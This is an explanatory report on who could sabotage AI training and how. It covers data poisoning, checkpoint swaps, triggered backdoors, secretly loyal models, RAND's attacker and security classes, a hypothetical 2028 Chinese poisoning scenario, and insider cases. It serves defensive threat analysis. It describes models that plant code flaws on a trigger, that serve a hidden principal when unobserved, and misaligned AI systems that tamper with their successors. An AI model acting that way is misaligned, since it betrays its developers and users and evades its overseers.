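# Who could sabotage the training of AI systems: states, insiders, criminals and others

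## What a training-time attack requires

A training-time attack is deliberate, unauthorised interference with an artificial intelligence (AI) model while its developer is still making it. The attacker changes the data the model learns from, the code that runs the training, or the weights, which are the numbers learned in training that make up the model. This can make the model weaker or biased, or make it secretly serve someone other than its owner. Wording a request so that a finished chatbot ignores its safety rules affects one conversation at a time, but whatever an attacker plants during training is distributed with every copy of the model.

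Most of the worry is about large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and about frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable of them. In information security, stealing such a model is a breach of confidentiality, and tampering with it is a breach of integrity. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that integrity has had much less attention and that nobody has yet mapped the threats to it as has been done for theft.

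### From web text to a released model

Developers start by collecting text for training. They use software to copy web pages, public code and reference works such as Wikipedia, buy more text from commercial aggregators, and filter out whatever looks like junk. In pre-training, the first stage, the model works through trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts each one from those before it, while the training process slightly adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions.

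The first place an attacker can interfere with training is the public web, which is open to everyone. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) points out that an attacker may only need to leave corrupted material where a future model is likely to ingest it. This is the simplest form of data poisoning. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator did this to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, text that Pliny had placed in public code repositories ended up in the training data, and users could then exploit it to get round the model's safety rules. But an attacker on the open web lacks control and cannot tell whether filters will drop the text, whether the developer will use it, or what effect it will have if used.

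An attacker can also reach training data through the developer's suppliers. Aggregators sell collections of text, and labelling firms pay people to write sample answers or score a model's answers. Someone who works for such a firm, or has broken into it, can alter the data before the developer receives it. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on planted behaviour in AI, calls it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the outside datasets and ready-made models it builds on.

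Training also relies on other people's software, much of it open source, and a supply-chain attack reaches the developer through a component it trusts. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked experts which routes into an AI company various attackers could use. The experts rated compromise of the software supply chain as feasible even for amateurs, but thought tampering with hardware was much harder for anyone without factory connections or a lasting presence on site. They were judging attempts to steal research secrets, though, and it is simpler to make a compromised program leak a document than to make it change a training run in a chosen way.

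Post-training turns the raw text-predictor into a usable assistant. The developer shows it sample answers and rewards it both for answers that people or other AI systems score highly and for success on practice tasks (reinforcement learning environments). The datasets for this stage are much smaller and mostly private, so poisoning them usually takes inside access. Banerjee and Aarne think that such an attack may succeed more often than poisoning the web, because an insider can study the filters before writing the poison, and because developers probably vet post-training data less strictly than text from strangers. Outsiders can still influence a developer's model if it is trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because a coordinated group can reward the answers it wants to see more of. Hershkovitz cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, as an early example of users steering a system.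 In 2016 they rapidly changed its behaviour just by talking to it.

AI systems now produce some of the training material, which gives attackers more openings. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists what a rogue employee or model could corrupt from inside a company: machine-written pre-training text, practice tasks, evaluations, data meant to align the next model with its developer's intentions, training code, and the AI systems that do the scoring.

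A saboteur who can reach the training code or the machines it runs on does not need poisoned text. They can slow the developer down with a well-placed bug that wastes computing time. Banerjee and Aarne exclude such attacks from their study but consider them quite plausible, especially in an AI arms race between the United States and China.

Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, which an attacker could damage or replace. Crude damage, such as setting blocks of weights to zero or adding random noise, is noticeable because the model's errors jump above the logged curve. A more worrying attack is to train a doctored version elsewhere, at leisure, and swap it for the genuine file. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* suggests that a swap could be much easier than sophisticated poisoning, since the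 attacker can shape the replacement directly and the developer has never audited it. The developer can guard against swaps by signing each checkpoint and verifying its digital fingerprint at every step.

A training-time attack can still happen after a model's release. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* observes that frontier models are never really done training, because developers keep updating them while the public uses them.

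### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks by purpose. One category, model sabotage, makes a model less capable, or slower or more expensive to train and run. For example, a coding assistant might come out of months of training unable to do jobs its predecessor did easily, while its developer wrongly assumes the cause was an honest mistake and searches for it. Standard tests quickly catch a large drop in ability, so a saboteur who wants to stay unnoticed has to keep the drop small.

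Model subversion makes the model act in the attacker's interest. The mildest form is a general bias. For example, everyone who asks for a summary of a border dispute might get one government's version. Because the slant appears in every answer on the subject, an evaluator can find it by asking often enough, though it is harder to agree on what a neutral answer would have been.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the model encounters a particular cue, called the trigger. For example, a coding assistant might write secure login code for everyone until it sees a certain defence contractor's name in a file, and then leave a small vulnerability. The trigger can be a random string that only the attacker knows, a circumstance such as the naming habits of American government programmers, or a combination of two conditions, so that the developer's own tests never set it off. Some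 backdoors only switch off the model's safety rules. Forethought treats these as a possible step towards a more ambitious attack, since an insider could use the unlocked model to help attack its successor.

The most serious form of training-time attack gives a model a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a secretly loyal model as one that serves the interests of a particular actor, its principal, without the knowledge of its operators, auditors and users. The principal might be a foreign state or an executive of the company that built the model. An AI office assistant with such a loyalty could handle mail, hiring and purchasing faultlessly for months, but steer a contract to a favoured firm whenever it judged that nobody would check.

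*A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the same work, adds to the definition the condition that somebody must have caused the loyalty on purpose. This condition matters for the closest real case, which involved Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 was consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and resulted from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If xAI is right, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty under this definition, although its behavior looked much like one.

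A secret loyalty differs from a backdoor in how much the attacker decides in advance. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* explains that a backdoor attacker chooses both the trigger and the response. To create a loyalty, the attacker supplies only a goal, and the model works out when to act and what to do. Mixed forms are possible, such as a loyalty that stays dormant until someone enters a password. Banerjee and Aarne add that the poisoning may be technically identical in both cases, with a more capable model doing more with it. The grade of attack an attacker can achieve therefore depends on the target model's abilities as well as their own.

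### Access, and the difference between reading and writing

The points of attack along the pipeline differ most in who can get at them.

| Access the attacker needs | Where the attacker can interfere | What holds the attacker back |
|---|---|---|
| None | Public web text and code; users' ratings of answers | No view of the filters, and no say in what the developer uses |
| A supplier's | Purchased data, human scores, open-source software, ready-made models | The developer may inspect the delivery, or drop it |
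| The developer's own | Post-training data, practice tasks, training code, stored weights | Logs, reviews and watchful colleagues |

An employee legitimately has the developer's access, and an intruder can gain it with stolen passwords. Outsiders can also gain supplier access, because many open-source projects accept contributions from strangers.

Within any of these systems, a company can grant read access and write access separately. Read access lets a person see or copy what the system holds, and write access lets a person change it. A thief needs only read access, but a saboteur needs write access somewhere. The US research organisation RAND (2024) notes in its study of how to protect model weights that most work with weights does not require flexible read access to the full file, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that resists copying. The developer could also let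 hundreds of researchers run a model but allow only a few to replace it. Because the two permissions are separate, a breach in which hackers copied documents is weak evidence that they could have altered a training run.

An attacker can poison public training data without changing anything inside the company, because anyone can write to the web. But outsiders can't read the dataset that the developer finally assembles from it, so read access inside the company becomes useful to the attacker. In Banerjee and Aarne's opening scenario, set in 2028, Chinese operatives steal engineers' credentials, work out from the company's filtering software what kind of text gets through, and flood public code repositories with it. Such an intrusion would look like ordinary espionage to the company's security staff, if they noticed it at all. Forethought therefore suggests that companies may need to restrict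 knowledge of their filters even among their own employees.

### RAND's classes of attacker

How much skill and money an attacker needs is easier to discuss with a common scale, and RAND's study supplies the one that most of the field uses. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted hacking operations into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions:

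| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing in place |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, or the insider's access |
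| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, state interception of communications |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

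A class describes an operation, and one actor can run operations of several classes. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can mount OC4 operations more than a hundred times a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations that the most capable states care about most. A country that can run OC5 operations will therefore not necessarily assign a thousand specialists to every AI company. The budgets for each class can also be misleading when the attacker is a state. A flaw in a web browser might cost half a million dollars to find or buy, but a state that already has a stock of such flaws pays much less for one more attack.

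RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the classes of attacker, and each includes the measures of the levels below it. SL1 is ordinary good practice such as multi-factor login. SL2 applies good practice thoroughly and keeps weights on servers rather than personal machines, but does not yet account for attacks by insiders. At SL3, the company lets fewer people reach the weights, requires more than one person to approve sensitive steps, and runs a programme to detect insider threats. SL4 isolates the stored weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. RAND expects each of these four levels to stop its matching class in most cases. For SL5, it says only that one could plausibly claim such a system thwarts most top-priority state operations. The SL5 Task Force, a project to draft a standard for that level, says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice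 at frontier developers falls short of it.

RAND designed the whole scheme for the theft of weights. RAND calls model integrity important but does not cover it in the study, and the study's list of 38 attack methods omits data poisoning because poisoning is unlikely to be part of a theft. The scheme therefore overstates some requirements and understates others when it is applied to sabotage.

Sabotaging a model is in some ways easier than stealing its weights. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, which RAND considers an advantage for the defender because such a large transfer is easier to notice and block. A saboteur doesn't need to take anything large out. Banerjee and Aarne cite an Anthropic experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, and a limit on outgoing data wouldn't keep those documents out of the training data. No security level controls what people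 publish on the web, so a company could protect its weights to SL5 and still train on text that anyone may have written.

Sabotage is harder than theft in other ways. A thief has succeeded once the file arrives, but a saboteur's change has to pass the filters, take hold in the model, escape the developer's tests and still work months later. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes an attacker who plants a loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long training run and must then hope that three more months of legitimate training do not remove it. The attacker would also want to check that the loyalty has taken hold, but a defender might be able to detect it with the same test.

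A developer who finds tampering in time can also undo it, unlike the theft of a file, by going back to an earlier checkpoint and paying to train again. If the developer finds it late, the damage has already spread outside the company. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the company takes nine months to notice that its coding assistant has been planting flaws, and by then nobody can tell which software is safe.

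The operational capacities are still a fair measure of what a saboteur can bring to an attack, but the security levels are a less reliable guide to what will stop it.

### Four tests for an attacker

Whether an actor could and would carry out a training-time attack depends on its access, its skill and resources, its motive, and its tolerance of discovery. Banerjee and Aarne profile actors under much the same headings.

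RAND's scale combines access and resources in a single number. It puts criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees together in OC3 because defending against either takes a comparable investment. Their means of sabotage differ greatly, since the syndicate has ten professionals but no access to the training data, while the employee may have access and nothing else. Different kinds of skill also need to be rated separately. The professions RAND lists for its higher classes are cybersecurity, human intelligence gathering and physical operations, and a team could excel at all of them without knowing how to make a model behave in a chosen way after further training.

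An actor who can tamper with a model can often steal it instead, or attack something else for quicker profit, so the motive has to be a reason to prefer tampering. Tolerance of discovery is the attacker's willingness to risk the consequences of exposure, such as prison for an employee or retaliation against a state. Exposure does no harm to some attackers, such as a lone researcher who poisons a model to prove a point and wants the public to know.

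The actors to whom these tests apply are the following.

- States have intelligence services and military hackers with money and patience, and Banerjee and Aarne rank them as the likeliest attackers.
- Employees and contractors of a developer already hold some of the access that outsiders must fight for.
- Executives and technical leads can often override security controls and give a business reason for doing so.
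- Data vendors, labelling firms and software maintainers supply what goes into training, and may act for themselves or serve as someone else's way in.
- Criminal groups hack for profit and have well-tried ways of making it elsewhere.
- Rival companies would gain if a competitor's model came out worse.
- Terrorist organisations have political aims and small budgets, which push them towards crude poisoning of public data.
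- Activists, hobbyists and independent researchers work alone or in small groups, mostly through public data.
- AI systems that help to build their successors might tamper with them, in pursuit of goals that nobody intended.

Several of these actors can work together. For example, a foreign intelligence service can recruit an employee, who can hand the technical work to an AI system.

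## The view that states are the likeliest attackers

Banerjee and Aarne think states are the actors most likely to corrupt a frontier model. Intelligence services can pay for long operations against well-defended targets, and they hold stocks of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. States also have more to gain than most attackers, because sabotage could weaken a rival or give them an advantage in battle. For example, a sabotaged military drone could work faultlessly in every test but fail to engage targets carrying a certain marking. States have sabotaged technology before. Banerjee and Aarne cite Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's nuclear programme, and Triton, malware that attacks industrial control systems. They think the main restraint on states is the risk that the victim will work out who was responsible and retaliate.

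Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely attackers. An employee doesn't need to break in and knows where monitoring is weak, but the threat of prison deters some people. Terrorist organisations are moderately likely to try, but less likely than a state to succeed because they have small budgets and modest skills. Banerjee and Aarne don't rate AI systems with unintended goals. They think current models probably lack the intelligence and independence for such an attack, but that later models, which will help train their successors, may have enough of both.

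Criminals are not among the likeliest attackers, since ransomware and data theft pay better for less work. Banerjee and Aarne consider one money-making scheme, in which the attacker poisons a model that investment funds consult and buys shares before the model starts to recommend them. But the scheme would depend on traders following the model's advice, on good timing and on regulators missing the trades.

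| Actor | Banerjee and Aarne's judgement | Motive | Way in | If caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | Most likely | Geopolitical competition, intelligence, sabotage | Hacking, recruited staff, suppliers | Diplomatic costs, possible sanctions |
| Insiders | Moderately likely | Ideology, foreign recruitment, grievance | Access they already have | Prosecution |
| Terrorist organisations | Moderately likely to try, less likely to succeed | Political aims, military advantage | Public datasets | Military retaliation or prosecution |
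| Misaligned AI systems | A near-future concern | Goals that emerged in training | Their work inside the developer | Retraining or decommissioning |
| Criminals | Not leading candidates | Money | Not profiled | Not profiled |

These are Banerjee and Aarne's judgements, and they count no attempts and give no probabilities. The real attack they cite, on DeepSeek R1, was the work of a lone researcher, who fits none of their four main categories. They consider states the most likely attackers only relative to the others. In a footnote, they call state sabotage of AI unlikely for now, because the United States and China are not in an urgent race and AI is not yet instrumental to weapons development. But the military stakes are already rising. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) reported in its *Annual Threat Assessment* that AI had influenced targeting in recent conflicts.

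Hershkovitz's list is longer and includes criminals and rival companies. But his evidence for a criminal trade in poisoned datasets consists of academic experiments and web articles, not documented cases, so Banerjee and Aarne have the stronger case.

### The 2028 scenario, stage by stage

Banerjee and Aarne's study opens with a hypothetical scenario set in 2028, when AI agents write about 95% of new code at the top American technology companies. Chinese intelligence has spent years and billions breaking into codebases one by one, but defenders often patch the holes before anyone can use them. Subverting a single popular coding model would let it reach software across the whole economy.

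**Entry.** The operatives send tailored messages that trick several engineers into giving up their passwords. This step requires access and hacking skill, and China and Russia could very probably manage it. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times in December 2026 that both companies were at or just below RAND's SL3. That is below the level RAND thinks is needed to stop a leading state's standard operations. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* reports that Anthropic accepted in its reply that it must invest more against advanced state threats. OpenAI pointed to its many layers of protection. North Korea might get in by having its own people hired, while Iran would probably struggle.

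Attackers need only read access to study the company's filtering software, but they must keep that access over time, and someone on the team must understand how developers train frontier models. China has a large pool of AI talent, so it is better placed to do this than Russia, and much better placed than North Korea or Iran.

A calculation by Banerjee and Aarne illustrates how much this knowledge helps an attacker. If 250 poisoned documents are enough, as in the Anthropic experiment, and the filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker without it would have to get about 250,000 into the collected data for 250 to remain. An attacker who knows how to write text that passes the filter would need little more than 250. The experiment used models of up to 13 billion parameters, so the figure of 250 may not hold for a frontier model with trillions.

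Every state passes the access test for planting the poison, because anyone can post code in a public repository. The skill test is much harder. The poison has to teach the model to add subtle flaws, such as a gap in the login logic, only when comments and naming styles suggest American software. The flaws must also be rare enough to pass for an AI programmer's ordinary mistakes. Banerjee wrote in a blog post before the study that post-training might remove poison introduced this early. A careful attacker would want to rehearse on its own models, which favours China among America's adversaries.

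After the sabotage, the attacker may have to wait months for the developer to release the model, and gains nothing in the meantime. The attacker therefore needs a motive that doesn't depend on a quick gain, and must tolerate the risk of discovery. This suits China and Russia, which the U.S. Intelligence Community describes as already preparing positions for cyberattacks on the United States. North Korea usually wants money sooner. The developer may also not be looking very hard for a backdoor. Nevo observes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that one planted for use in wartime doesn't affect a company's profits in peacetime.

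Banerjee doubts that this particular backdoor would stay hidden long enough, because it fires on American code of every kind and someone could well notice it in testing before release. He would worry more about a backdoor that responds to one obscure phrase, which the operatives then insert into codebases they have already penetrated. But such a backdoor affects only the software that contains the phrase, so the attackers lose most of the reach that made the model worth attacking.

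Finally, the operatives exploit the flaws in a coordinated attack on financial, military and industrial systems. They need enough hackers to find and enter the vulnerable systems, and a government willing to face the response. China and Russia have the hackers, but neither is likely to accept the consequences outside a war or a near-war crisis. Iran is already fighting the United States and has less to lose, but it lacks the means for an operation on this scale.

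China could therefore carry out the whole sequence, as could the United States and its allies against a Chinese model. It is less certain that Russia could.

### How the states compare

British figures support the claim that states are the most dangerous intruders. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the majority of the most serious incidents now come directly or indirectly from states, although criminal attacks remain more common (Al-Monitor, 2026). His agency handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and linked about 75% of them to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. These figures are evidence of what states can do, but not that they want to tamper with AI models. The ratings below are rough judgements based on the official assessments and the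 other evidence discussed here.

| State | Cyber capability | Access to frontier developers | Interest in sabotaging models |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Very high | Good, through hacking and recruitment | Moderate, but copying pays better for now |
| Russia | Very high | Uncertain | Moderate, with much of its effort going into Ukraine |
| North Korea | High | Possible, through workers with false identities | Low, since it mainly wants money and weapons secrets |
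| Iran | Moderate | Poor | High while it is at war |
| United States and allies | Very high | Good, against Chinese developers | Moderate, and rising if China closes the gap |

A 2025 assessment by American agencies called China the top military and cyber threat and said that it sought to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030, as Dawn reported. The 2026 edition repeats the 2030 date and calls China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American government and private networks. In June 2026 the FBI and its partners in four allied countries warned that Chinese military intelligence was also recruiting people through professional networking sites, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, 'Five Eyes' Allies Warn of LinkedIn China Spying Threat* (2026).

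Officials describe China as taking from AI developers rather than tampering with their models. In September 2026, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). If Chinese companies learn from American models, China has a reason not to make those models generally worse, since doing so would also worsen the answers its companies copy. A backdoor with a narrow trigger would carry less of that risk.

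Russia has the skill, and the 2026 assessment rates it a persistent and advanced threat. But the campaign that Anthropic linked to Russian hackers in September 2026 was aimed at Ukrainian government, military and diplomatic targets, not AI companies. The best evidence of Russian interest in what models learn is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Kremlin stories. Hershkovitz reports more than 1,900 links to these sites across 44 language editions of Wikipedia and concludes that the network has successfully poisoned training data. Banerjee, however, found no good evidence that its articles reach training data and affect models. He cites a preliminary study in which only 5% of chatbot answers repeated the disinformation, mostly on narrow topics with few reliable sources, where a chatbot searching the web may find nothing better. Banerjee's reading fits the evidence better,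 because the Wikipedia links show that someone placed the material but not that a model learned from it.

North Korean IT workers use false identities to get jobs at foreign companies, and the U.S. Intelligence Community warns that North Korea's growing use of insiders threatens even well-defended targets. In 2025, British officials judged that such workers were "almost certainly" targeting UK firms, The Independent reported. A programmer hired under a false name might be given write access. North Korean hackers have also stolen data from a Californian defence company involved in AI development, according to Phillips in *Google Warns Chinese and Russian Hackers Are Targeting US Defense Companies*. But stealing cryptocurrency is a more profitable use of North Korea's hackers. Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, said they probably stole $2 billion of it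 in 2025. Banerjee and Aarne think North Korea would become much more interested in backdoors if AI agents took over routine work in the American government.

Iran has the strongest immediate motive but the weakest means. In March 2026 Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, described its government as intact but largely degraded by American and Israeli attacks. The *Annual Threat Assessment* notes that Iran's hackers have succeeded mainly against poorly defended targets and weaker opponents, such as Albania. They may also care little about being discovered. In the same month as Gabbard's statement, a group linked to Iran publicly claimed to have erased 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company. Iran could try crude poisoning of public data, but the 2028 operation seems beyond its abilities.

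None of these official warnings is about sabotaged training. The AI and cyber chapters of the 2026 assessment do not mention it, although Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reports that this edition treats AI far more prominently than earlier ones. Former officials who testified to Congress in July also focused on theft. This is only weak evidence that no state is trying to sabotage training. The assessment is a public document, and a critic in The National Interest (2026) complained that it hedges on specific cyber operations now under way.

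### American sabotage of Chinese models

Most writing on this threat treats the United States as the victim, but Banerjee links both of the state operations he cites as precedents to the United States. They are Stuxnet and Operation Merlin. In Merlin, the CIA passed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran. The operation closely resembles data poisoning because it relied on the victim to pick up the bad material and build the fault into its own work.

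Chinese developers are exposed to the same trick. The text that compromised DeepSeek R1 was on GitHub, a code-hosting site that Microsoft owns. Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers, may give attackers a more direct route. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with its Claude models between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, and accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of using Claude's answers as training data, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). A company that can recognise accounts used for distillation could send them subtly faulty answers, on its own initiative or at its government's request. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this.

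Researchers have hidden a model's traits in harmless-looking data, such as lists of numbers, but Banerjee notes that this works only when the model that writes the data and the model trained on it share a base model. Claude and a Chinese model do not, so faults passed from one to the other would have to be in the visible content of Claude's answers, where a careful developer might find them.

The United States has a similar motive to sabotage Chinese training. US intelligence describes leadership in AI as a first-mover advantage and China as the country most able to take it away, so the US government would welcome a failed Chinese training run. But Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, and American businesses run them, so a planted flaw could end up in American software. The US government can also slow China openly by restricting exports of advanced chips. Defense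 One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that it has recently been easing those restrictions, to the dismay of Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI. Easing them seems inconsistent with an urgent wish to hold China back. Still, there is little reason to think that the United States has less capability or access for sabotage than China does.

### Scarce tools and competing uses

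Even a rich state has to choose its targets. Banerjee and Aarne accept that states have a limited supply of zero-days and may not want to waste them on lower-priority targets. People who can both run an intrusion and predict what a model will learn from planted text must be even scarcer.

However, the scenario uses few of the scarce tools. The operatives get in with stolen passwords and plant poisoned data on public websites, so they may not need a zero-day. RAND estimates more than a hundred OC4 operations a year for each top cyber power, so an AI company need not be a state's first priority to be attacked. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, told the same House hearing that frontier model companies are exactly where China's Ministry of State Security would be looking. The developers seem to agree, since they have begun hiring from American intelligence agencies to counter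 foreign spies, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. AI tools may also ease the shortage of hackers. The shortage of people who can design reliable poison is harder to dismiss, and it limits smaller states the most.

A second objection is that spies have better uses for the same access. An intelligence service that controls an engineer's account can read research plans for as long as nobody notices, and its country's companies can use what it learns. Sabotage puts that access at risk, because a developer that discovers the tampering will investigate and may find the spies.

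The 2028 scenario partly avoids the conflict, because its operatives change nothing inside the company and could learn how the filters work through ordinary spying. States also don't save all their access for espionage, since American agencies report preparations for sabotage in critical infrastructure. But the spies still run a risk, because investigators could trace a poisoned model back to whoever had studied the filters.

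For now, the objection about competing uses is the stronger of the two. The attacks on AI companies that Western agencies have publicly described are theft and copying, which bring quick and fairly certain benefits. War could make sabotage more attractive, and so could a race in which delaying a rival was more useful than learning from it. An intelligence service that had already broken in to spy would then have a head start, because it would know what the filters let through.

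## The view that the greater danger is already inside the companies

In the 2028 scenario, Chinese operatives need stolen passwords and much patience to learn how a company filters its training data. An engineer on the company's data team learns this on the job and may also be able to change the data. Several researchers therefore think that access matters more than resources, and that some of the most dangerous attackers already work inside the companies.

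Tom Davidson makes this case in a note for Forethought, a research organisation. He considers attackers including foreign powers, employees, and misaligned AI systems, meaning systems with goals their developer did not intend. But in two of the three attacks that worry him most, an insider takes a crucial step. In one, an employee inserts a password into the company's code or into the standing instructions that a deployed model receives. The password activates a loyalty planted in the model earlier, and copies that have seen the password pass it on to other copies. Davidson also suspects that frontier developers don't yet reliably stop anyone from swapping in a doctored model, so an insider with the right permissions might not need data poisoning. He calls the note rough and thinks such attacks could become catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research.

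Banerjee and Aarne's study of who is likely to corrupt a model rates insiders as only moderately likely attackers, behind states. In his own essay in May 2026, Banerjee put company leaders alongside states at the top of his list. That essay asks who could plant a loyalty that helps a small group seize power once AI systems do most AI research. He expects several states to have covert inside access by then, so his worries about states and company leaders partly concern the same people. Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, also name both company executives and hostile states as possible principals.

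An intern, a spy, a chief executive and an AI agent have very different kinds of access, though, and different reasons to misuse it.

### Staff with a grievance or a cause

The clearest public case comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In an internal memo of 5 November 2024, ByteDance accused an intern named Tian of tampering with code in June and July that year to disrupt model training for a research project. ByteDance said in the memo that he did it because he was dissatisfied with how the team allocated resources, according to Shine's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. ByteDance had dismissed him in August and reported him to his university.

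By the time of the memo, a more dramatic version was circulating on social media. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, described posts about malicious code in ByteDance's training cluster and up to $10 million in damage. Some posts claimed that the culprit had attended meetings about the problem and pretended to know nothing. ByteDance confirmed the dismissal but said that claims of 8,000 graphics processors and losses of tens of millions of dollars were "seriously exaggerated". It said the interference affected one research project in its commercial technology team, but none of its commercial products or large models.

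ByteDance then sued Tian in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. TechNode reported that legal experts thought the 8 million yuan was in line with the direct losses, including wasted computing power. Chen wrote in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* that the company sued because Tian kept denying any wrongdoing.

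The outcome became widely known only in October 2026, after Bloomberg saw the ruling. 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's story, reports that the court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) for breach of contract and to forfeit all his wages. The payment was a sixteenth of what ByteDance had asked for. Tian now admits that he shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers. He calls this a vigilante act and accepts that it was wrong. His account is milder than ByteDance's, and the finding of breach of contract doesn't settle which is accurate.

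On either account, one junior person could disrupt a large company's research without breaking in. Tian was unusually able for someone so junior. He had spent three years at ByteDance, according to IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, and was the first author of a prize-winning paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. But stopping someone else's program takes little talent. The case is no evidence that he could have subverted a model, and ByteDance never accused him of trying to.

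Wang, an engineer at another Beijing company, had an even pettier motive. Prosecutors found that he wanted storage space so that an acquaintance could run models on the company's machines. In September 2024 he logged into an old group of servers with a password that still worked, although his department was supposed to have given up its access. He ordered the system to delete another department's files and went home. Maintenance staff stopped the deletion 17 hours later, as 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) recounts. By then 89 terabytes were gone, including training data and models developed in-house, and the company's AI training had stopped. Wang said he had thought the files were useless. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison.

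Anyone with write access can make a training run fail, because almost any failure serves the purpose. But someone who wants to subvert the model has to know how a change to the data or code will affect its behaviour, and then get that change past colleagues who work on the same model.

Banerjee and Aarne also list ideology as a motive for insiders, but neither of these men seems to have had an ideological motive. An employee who thought the company was building something dangerous could slow it down with methods as crude as Wang's. They could also resign and speak out, with much less risk of prison. An employee who wanted to give a model different values would have to succeed at subversion.

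### Staff who work for a state

A state can recruit someone who already works for a developer, or get its own agent hired. Either way, the state gains access that its hackers would otherwise have to break in to get, and the insider gains technical help. The insider could also tell the state whether an attack had survived the company's tests, which an outsider who poisons public data may never find out.

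The best-documented case at an AI company is much less clear-cut. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over roughly a year. The files covered the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains large models. Prosecutors said he had an intern use his identity card to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China promoting a start-up. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage related to AI, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026).

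In August the judge overturned the espionage part of the conviction because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his copying would benefit the Chinese government. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the judge later sentenced him to just under a year in prison for the thefts. Ding had started copying months before a Chinese company offered him a job, and he applied to a Chinese government talent programme only afterwards. He looks more like an employee hoping to sell his services to China than one whom China had recruited. He took documents, which required only read access, and nobody accused him of altering anything.

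North Korea's practice of placing IT workers abroad under false names is better established. But North Korea values these workers partly for their wages, which sabotage could end. The American and British warnings about them show that a hostile state can get its people hired by foreign companies, but not that it has placed anyone on a team that trains frontier models. That would require a candidate with rarer skills, who would probably face closer checks.

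A recruited insider is also a valuable source of secrets, so outside wartime a state has the same reason to avoid sabotage as it has with a hacked account.

### Executives and technical leads

Security controls restrain executives less than anyone else. A rule that two people must approve every change to a model restrains an engineer because the engineer can't choose the second person. But a chief executive or head of research may be able to appoint that person, order an exception or keep a project secret from most of the company.

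Banerjee adds that senior people can access the training systems directly and can use helpful-only models, which have not been trained to refuse harmful requests. He also expects their jobs to be among the last that AI takes over, so they would still be in place when AI systems do most of the research and a loyal model could pass its loyalty on to the next one.

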